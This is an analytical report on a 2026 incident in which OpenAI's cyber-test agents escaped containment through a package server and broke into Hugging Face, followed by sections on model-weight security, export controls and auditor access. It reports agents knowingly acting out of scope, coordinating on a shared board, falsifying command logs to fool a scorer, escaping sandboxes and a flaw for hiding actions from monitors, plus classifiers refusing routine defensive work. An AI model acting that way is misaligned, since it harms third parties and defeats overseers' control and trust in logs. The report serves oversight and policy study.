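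Each agent ran in its own container, a closed-off software environment with no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server. OpenAI assumed that the agents could use the server only for packages, but the server could reach the internet, and the agents shared one login for it. The isolation therefore depended on a program that, as far as investigators could tell, was not designed to keep its users apart.

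METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and that about 1,200 of them used the package server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

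### From the first warnings to the attribution

Agents had been misusing the package server for weeks before the attack. The main dates are these:

- 26 May: agents reached the internet through the server. An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this activity at around the same time.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
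- 5 July: after an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.
- 8 July: agents reached the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cut them off.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected it with its own agents, while investigating a separate alert from the day before.
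- 21 July: OpenAI made this public.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system had attacked it but not which model was responsible. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified the system as its own a week after the attack ended.

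Resuming testing on 7 July looks like the worst mistake. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs and closed the flaws it knew about, but agents still depended on the same kind of server. They reached the internet about three hours after the earliest run in METR's data began. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the message board, and concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them.

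The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Little customer data was lost. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

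### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR agrees that the agents were trying to pass the test, but found that they were mainly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked.

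Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use could not yield the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Both figures can be right only if models have got accepted answers to some impossible tasks in other ways. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

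Agents given impossible tasks soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could then produce the correct flag without attacking anything. However, they had read the published paper on the benchmark and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so any of these agents could apparently have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

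METR has better evidence on motive than Hugging Face because it had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. But it had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. METR acknowledges that it may have missed errors and could not rule out deliberately misleading summaries. Its agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from its review, so the account of which safeguards failed comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

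The agents' motive affects which safeguards would have worked. The agents already had the answers, so protecting the answers better would have done little to stop them. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped more.

### What a contained test needs

Network isolation has to cover every service an agent can reach, including those that connect to the internet on its behalf. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new offline environment with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack it, and they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The exercise was meant to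 find flaws, but finding so many serious ones in a newly strengthened system suggests that others remain.

Each run also needs its own credentials, with narrow permissions that expire when the run ends. Before July, one shared login gave all the agents a meeting place. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server. Operators therefore have to clear away whatever a run leaves behind before starting the next one.

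Logs have to be kept where agents cannot tamper with them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had falsified the record of a command. These were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, whereas METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two may mean different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy, and an investigator needs to know which record to trust. In October, METR and Redwood also reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

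Monitoring has to happen in real time, and someone has to respond to its alerts. OpenAI is extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI now knows what to look for, which makes the system look better. The monitoring also depends on future models writing down their plans as openly as these did.

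In July, OpenAI had no quick way to stop everything at once. It took three days after the attribution to shut down the known runs of the internal model's family, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version. A means of stopping a run also needs regular testing. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI's ability to detect escapes had improved much more than its ability to stop them.

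Finally, someone must be responsible for each of these safeguards. OpenAI has promised a protocol that will clarify who decides whether to pause a test, isolate a system or warn outsiders. Assigning these responsibilities is harder when a contractor runs the test. The developer knows the model and decides which filters to switch off, the contractor builds the test environment, and a cloud company may own the machines. The contract should name one party responsible for each safeguard and let at least one person stop the run without asking permission, because otherwise an alert may go to someone who can't act on it.

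### Misconfigured tests and disobedient models

Tests at other organisations also went wrong in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The security firm Irregular had incidents while testing models from Meta and Google, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said the incidents at AISI and Irregular were separate from its own.

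These cases include two kinds of failure. In the first, the operator misconfigures the test by leaving a connection open or pointing the model at the wrong target. A model told to attack everything on a network may then attack a real company as if it were part of the exercise. In the second, the model does something its instructions rule out. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a model that followed its instructions would have caused the same harm.

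In the Hugging Face break-in, the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Anthropic's description of its own cases points more towards misconfiguration, though a model may still have had signs that its targets were real.

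OpenAI's mistakes also contributed, including some made during training. On 8 May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get internet access through the package server. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run for the internal model, which was sometimes rewarded when the probing worked. The company had also trained its models to collaborate, so agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

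A fully simulated test removes most of the doubt about misconfiguration, because no real system is exposed. In September AISI published results from such a test, for which it had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the victim relies on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were out of scope.

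AISI's result reverses that of OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which only Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the difference, since AISI's figure counts completed attacks. Astra may also have learned to behave well in situations like the July test without learning to behave well more generally. Either way, a good result in one simulation is a weak reason to relax containment for the next test.

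### The case for realistic tests

Strict isolation makes tests less realistic. Real attackers download tools, read documentation and move through live services. A model that can't do these things may score below its true ability and may more easily recognise the test as artificial. OpenAI faced a similar problem before July, when it gave some runs limited access to packages or web pages because their tasks required it.

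Evaluators can achieve much of this realism offline by copying the packages, documentation and websites that a task needs into a closed environment, although they have to keep the copies complete and up to date. If OpenAI had supplied the missing files for the spreadsheet task in May, the test would have been more realistic and the agent would have had less reason to look for a way out. AISI's simulation also shows that evaluators can observe a supply-chain attack without endangering a real supplier.

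Some questions do require a live target, such as whether a model can get past a security team actively defending a network. In those cases the evaluators can get the owner's consent, which Hugging Face was never asked for, and limit the connection to that one target.

Evaluators who switch off the filters can still instruct the model to attack only its assigned target. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and software from its coding product could cut its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But the agents in July recognized that their actions were out of scope and took them anyway, so instructions can only supplement the other safeguards.

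### Pauses in testing and training

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the internal research model five days later. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the September escape it paused training of its most capable models again, and resumed it on 1 October without internet access. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

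These pauses were reasonable, but they reduced the evidence for anyone overseeing the companies. OpenAI blocked one of its main tests of hacking ability 18 days before it had to say whether Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic's halt affected outside evaluators, whose results a regulator has most reason to trust. A law that requires tests for dangerous capabilities also needs to require secure places to run them, because without these a developer has to either endanger other people or remain ignorant of what its model can do.

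OpenAI has since called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training, rather than only at release, would cover models like the one behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI never intended to release. Someone outside the company would still have to check the argument, including its claims about containment.

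### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, a day after eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Australia has also opened an inquiry, and California cites incidents involving Australian government websites against OpenAI.

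A coalition of 15 states has demanded more openness from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. This is wrong, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. The mistake shows how easily officials assume that the danger begins when a product goes on sale.

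California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The other breaches of 2026 support his reply, but they do not excuse the decision to let the tests continue after the June alert.

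The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. METR had better access, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR admits that, when making judgement calls in drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. It has called for independent investigations that also look for causes in training and assess the planned fixes. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

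California's claims rest on general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition, which do not specify how to contain an AI test. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide what adequate containment required in July 2026.

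## Protecting the weights of models whose release is restricted

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models whose full abilities they consider too dangerous to offer to everyone, so each company gives different customers different versions. This restriction lasts only as long as nobody else has a copy of the weights.

### Who gets which version

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026 with a limited group of companies and institutions. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June. They got access through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive cybersecurity.

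On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a few Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block help with hacking. When they block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

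Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap in them usually gets only harmless material. This margin also hinders defenders, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* notes complaints that Fable 5 refused routine defensive work.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. In September OpenAI planned to give the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of testers and then to Blue customers. OpenAI's later access table is stricter. It limits reduced refusals to the Red tier, except that Blue users in an organisation approved for Red can also get them with GPT-6 Astra.

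| Version | Who can use it | Treatment of cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Classifiers block them and Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected Glasswing partners | Fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | The public | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Red | Approved security organisations | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a separate approval | Reduced refusals |

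Vetting gets harder when customers resell access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved partners build the models into their own security products and services. OpenAI can vet the partners, but has to rely partly on them to control who uses the products.

### What a thief would leave behind

Someone who copied the weights of Fable 5 would have the model without its classifiers, which are separate systems on Anthropic's side. They could then fine-tune the model to remove any refusals Anthropic had trained into it. Stealing the public Fable 5 would be nearly as serious as stealing the restricted Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model.

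The other safeguards depend on customers using the developer's servers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and OpenAI refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. If a thief ran a stolen copy, neither company would see the requests or have an account to close.

The developer also couldn't update the safeguards on a stolen copy. In June, Anthropic responded to a reported way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Every customer got the improved version when the model came back into service. A thief would keep using the old version, and the developer could not withdraw it.

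A thief would still need chips to run the model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 H100s, which means two standard eight-chip servers. That would put off an amateur, but a criminal group could rent the servers and a government could easily afford them.

### RAND's five security levels

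*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is the standard reference on protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level is likely to stop. The budgets below are RAND's illustrations of what an attacker might spend on a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources | Kinds of measure |
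|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | Software updates, strong passwords, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Good corporate practice, including encryption, monitoring and staff training |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, checks on insiders, hardened interfaces |
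| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million | Strong isolation, protection of weights during use, tight limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states, at top priority | A thousand people, years, $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, specialised hardware, strict physical and supply-chain security |

A company with a competent security department can reach the first two levels without changing how its researchers work. From the third level on, security slows research down. An engineer who used to copy a model to another cluster for an experiment now has to ask for approval and work through a restricted interface. At the fifth level, researchers would use a network with no outside connection, so even bringing in a new software package would take time.

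RAND thought that developers could carry out many of its most urgent recommendations within about a year, but that the most ambitious ones might take five. One of these is hardware that lets people query a model but never releases its weights, much as banks use sealed devices to hold encryption keys. In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

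The levels have two weaknesses as a basis for rules. A developer can adopt every listed measure and still lose its weights, because meeting a level means only that the developer will probably stop a given kind of attacker. A developer's report of no known thefts is also weak evidence that its weights are secure, since a competent spy leaves few traces.

The budgets are also from 2024. AISI's tests in late 2026 found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened but undefended network for $168. If AI makes skilled attacks this cheap, some criminal groups may soon be able to do what RAND expected only of state agencies, and a developer at level 3 would be less secure than RAND intended.

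### Slowing a transfer

Weights have one property that helps defenders, which is their size. A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. The time needed to move a file is

time = size / transfer rate

A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so moving it takes:

- 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, at 100 megabits per second
- 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, at 1 megabit per second

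The lower cap, 1 megabit per second, is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A token of text takes up roughly 4 bytes, so the cap allows about 31,000 tokens per second.

Capping outbound data is less effective at protecting a popular service. If the service produces a trillion tokens a day (an assumed round figure), its answers alone need about 370 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out the weights in six hours. The developer therefore has to cap each group of machines separately and also monitor the total, in case an attacker takes a little from each.

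A cap only slows a theft so that someone has time to notice it. If copying takes 22 hours, an alert on a Friday evening could easily go unanswered until the copy is complete, while 93 days allows for a fairly slow investigation. A thief who accepts some loss of quality can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the 93 days to 23. Caps don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the developer also needs guards and locked server rooms.

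### What developers promise and what outsiders have confirmed

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company reported more than 100 security controls, including approval by a second person for sensitive access and caps on outgoing traffic. The standard aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target Anthropic, so it falls slightly short of RAND's level 3 and well short of level 4. This gap is significant for a model like Mythos 5, because foreign intelligence services have the strongest reasons to want it.

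Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development when it lacked the required safeguards, including security. Version 3 took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and relies on published roadmaps and risk reports.

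Anthropic argues partly that no company can reach RAND's highest security level by itself, which is also RAND's view. But this is a better reason to seek government help than to drop the pause. Without the pause, poor security may embarrass Anthropic in a risk report, but the company can still train its next model.

In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra over security requirements that included better protection and encryption of the weights. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. It described the cost and delay to its research as great, and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. By the September release, OpenAI was also encrypting checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training.

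A pause that costs money is better evidence of intent than a promise, but it doesn't show that the new controls work. Neither company has published an independent finding that its weights are secure at any RAND level. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not assess how effective the safeguards were. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but those tests covered misuse through the model's normal interface, not theft of the weights.

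OpenAI's October exercise, in which its models escaped from hardened virtual machines, is probably the most informative published test of security. It suggests that developers also have to protect weights from the models themselves, which work inside the network and took control of an internal server in July.

Work on the highest level is still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes running models inside trusted execution environments to protect weights while they are in use, but says that doing this at the scale of AI data centres needs more research. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, is drafting designs for level 5 so that they are ready when developers need them.

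### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US government has already tested how well it can restrict a model hosted on its developer's servers. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

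Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a check at login would not have been enough, because companies connect models to internal tools, customer services and autonomous agents. A foreign employee may use the model through one of these without logging in to Anthropic.

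Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department exempted Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex to its letter. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. S&P Global (2026) later called this a partial reversal, but Anthropic and *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) report that the department removed the restrictions on both models.

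The factual basis for the directive was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that people would bypass the safeguards more generally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the technique narrow and warned that the same standard would halt almost every new model. The company later found that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration.

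Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said they did not have to. The government has not published the assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how serious the problem was.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for restricting all foreigners. BIS had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer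 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

### Hosted models and copied ones

Whatever its legal merits, the order worked within hours. One American company controlled access to the models, and anyone with an account could see that they had stopped responding, so the government needed no inspectors. S&P Global quotes Kessler warning other developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

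The government could not enforce the order as written. It wanted to exclude foreigners, but without a way to establish who was using the model, the only options were to shut out everyone or no one. With better identity checks, American defenders could have kept their access.

None of this would work on a stolen copy. The government would have to find out who had the copy, locate the chips it was running on and persuade another country to act. The government could also indict the thieves or ask cloud companies to refuse them, but the thieves could copy the file again long before a court case ended.

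Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology, but says that access to the weights probably is one. BIS would therefore have a firmer legal basis for forbidding a transfer of weights than for forbidding a conversation with the model, although it would have far less chance of undoing the transfer. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely distributed. It is unclear whether this exemption would cover stolen weights posted online, but by then a licence requirement would have little practical effect.

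The June dispute already involved a model that the department could not restrict. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5's demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Four members from both parties asked, in a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. If Anthropic's tests were right, the department had withdrawn a capability from American customers that anyone could get by downloading an open-weight model.

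### How much time security buys

Open-weight models are the main limit on what security can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months, and AISI puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. At that pace, a model that anyone can download would match GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, between January and April 2027. The estimates are averages, and the dates depend on companies continuing to publish strong models, but a developer can't count on having much more time than this.

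A rival can also get around weight security through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers it gets as an ordinary customer. Anthropic has accused foreign developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Caps on outgoing data don't prevent it, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes and look like normal customer traffic.

Tiered access makes a model's restricted skills harder to copy. A rival that asks Fable 5 about hacking mostly gets answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and so learns from that model instead. To copy the restricted skills, it would have to gain access to Glasswing or Daybreak Red, which have fewer customers, each easier to monitor.

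So security mostly buys time, and for cyberattacks the time can be valuable. Defenders with early access can find flaws and fix them before attackers have a comparable model. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix in every period h, the share still exposed after time t is

share exposed = (1/2)^(t / h)

If h is one month, about 6% are still exposed after four months and under 1% after seven. If h is six months, which may be more realistic for industrial equipment and hospitals, the shares are 63% and 45%. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that a head start of a few months can help a lot or only a little, depending on how fast people install updates.

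The lead also helps little if defenders can't use the model. The June order kept Mythos 5 from even the first approved partners for two weeks, more than a tenth of a four-month lead. Overcautious classifiers also waste some of the lead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered vetted customers a more permissive model because many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading ones.

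A four-month delay does less to protect against biological weapons, because new vaccines or better screening of DNA orders usually take longer than that to put in place. Restricting a model still keeps it from people who would misuse it during those months.

Spending five years on security can make sense even though a model's lead over open-weight models lasts only a few months, because each new generation renews the lead. A spy with lasting access to a developer's network gets every new model, possibly months before release, whereas a rival who waits for open weights is always behind. The five-year measures would protect the models of the early 2030s rather than Astra. The value of these measures depends on how dangerous those models are and whether open-weight developers are still only a few months behind, and nobody can forecast either with much confidence. RAND's level 3 is easier to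 justify, because much of it takes about a year and criminal groups are already a threat.

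## Access for auditors and regulators in the United States and Europe

Most of what outsiders know about developers' tests, containment failures and security comes from the developers. Outsiders need access to models, records and staff to check this information. The European Union can demand this access by law, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors. Elsewhere, access depends mostly on voluntary agreements, including the White House Accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

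| Arrangement | What outsiders may see | Can the developer refuse? | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and other information, then the model | Only at the risk of a fine | Orders to fix the problem, limits on sale, fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No, from 2028 | A public summary and possible state penalties |
| METR's agreement with Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with exceptions | Yes, the agreement is voluntary | METR publishes it |
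| White House Accord | Whatever a company and its auditor agree on | Yes | The company's own board committee oversees repairs |

### What each level of access can test

An evaluator who can only query the model uses it as a customer would. They can ask for malware in many different ways to test a claim that the public version refuses to write it, but they can't confirm that the model is unable to write it.

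To test whether a model can carry out an attack, an evaluator needs the developer to switch off the model's filters. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way in July. Such a test cannot show whether the filters would stop a customer from using the model for an attack, so judging a product requires access with the filters both on and off.

Internal access covers a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network calculates as it processes text. An evaluator who has the weights can fine-tune a copy of the model to test a claim that its refusals survive fine-tuning. But the evaluator can't determine from the weights whether the developer kept copyrighted books out of the training data, because the weights contain no list of that data.

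The deepest level adds access to training records, staff and logs. Auditors can use these to test a developer's claim that it never rewarded a model for getting around its restrictions. OpenAI sometimes did this with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Auditors cannot be sure that the company has handed over every relevant record, but interviews may reveal a gap if employees feel free to mention it.

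When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. This evidence let METR check Anthropic's argument without holding the model weights.

### Checking that the deployed model is the tested one

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March, and in June a customer wants to know whether the model on sale is the same one. The auditor needs four things to answer:

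1. A fingerprint of the tested weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single weight changes that number completely. The auditor has to calculate it on the machine that runs the tests, or the developer could supply the hash of another file.
2. A record of everything around the weights, including the filters, the hidden instructions, the tools and the limit on reasoning time. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but treat hacking requests very differently, so matching weights would not be enough.
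3. Records from the servers that answer customers, showing which file and settings each server loaded and when.
4. A way to check those records against the machines, with attestations from the chips or by inspection.

Inspecting every server is unnecessary if the auditor picks them at random and the developer can't predict the choice. If a fraction f of the servers runs a different model and the auditor inspects n of them, then

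P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the servers run a different model, 29 random inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one of those servers. If only 1% do, reaching the same probability takes about 300 inspections.

An auditor who can only query the model can instead compare its answers with those of the tested version. Suppose the tested model refused 90% of a set of dangerous requests and the model on sale refuses 80%. With 100 requests to each, the gap is two standard errors, which is borderline evidence of a change. With 1,000 requests to each, it is more than six. But the comparison would miss a change that appears only when a request contains a phrase the auditor doesn't know. A dishonest developer could also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to the tested version.

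Companies may change a model for harmless reasons, such as compressing its weights to make it cheaper to run. Requiring the deployed model to match the audited version exactly could also discourage improvements, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026. A workable rule would let developers register new versions and have the auditor repeat a short set of tests on each.

### The EU's powers

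The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the European Commission, gained powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains how these powers escalate. Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require corrections or restrict the model's availability.

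Article 101 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation, for example by refusing access, can be fined as much as one that breaches the Act's main duties.

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Wright and Mätzler, gives 24 August, which is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than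 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. The title seems to understate the obligation on providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, the rule for them is stricter, and the Commission can fine them for not answering.

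The Office's powers also differ between models and the products built on them. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises for AI systems that the Office supervises directly, including products that a developer builds on its own model. For models, the Office starts with documents that the company wrote. A company that offers a chatbot may therefore be open to inspections that it would not face for its model alone.

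Other people can tell the Commission what those documents omit. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission has set up a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

The Commission did not appear to have announced any fine or Article 92 evaluation of a model by early December, so it is unclear how much access it will insist on. It is under pressure both to act and to hold back. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, said the first three to six months would probably set the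 tone for years. But after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Meta has declined to sign the voluntary code that most large developers use to show compliance, so the Office will have to judge Meta's compliance by other evidence.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

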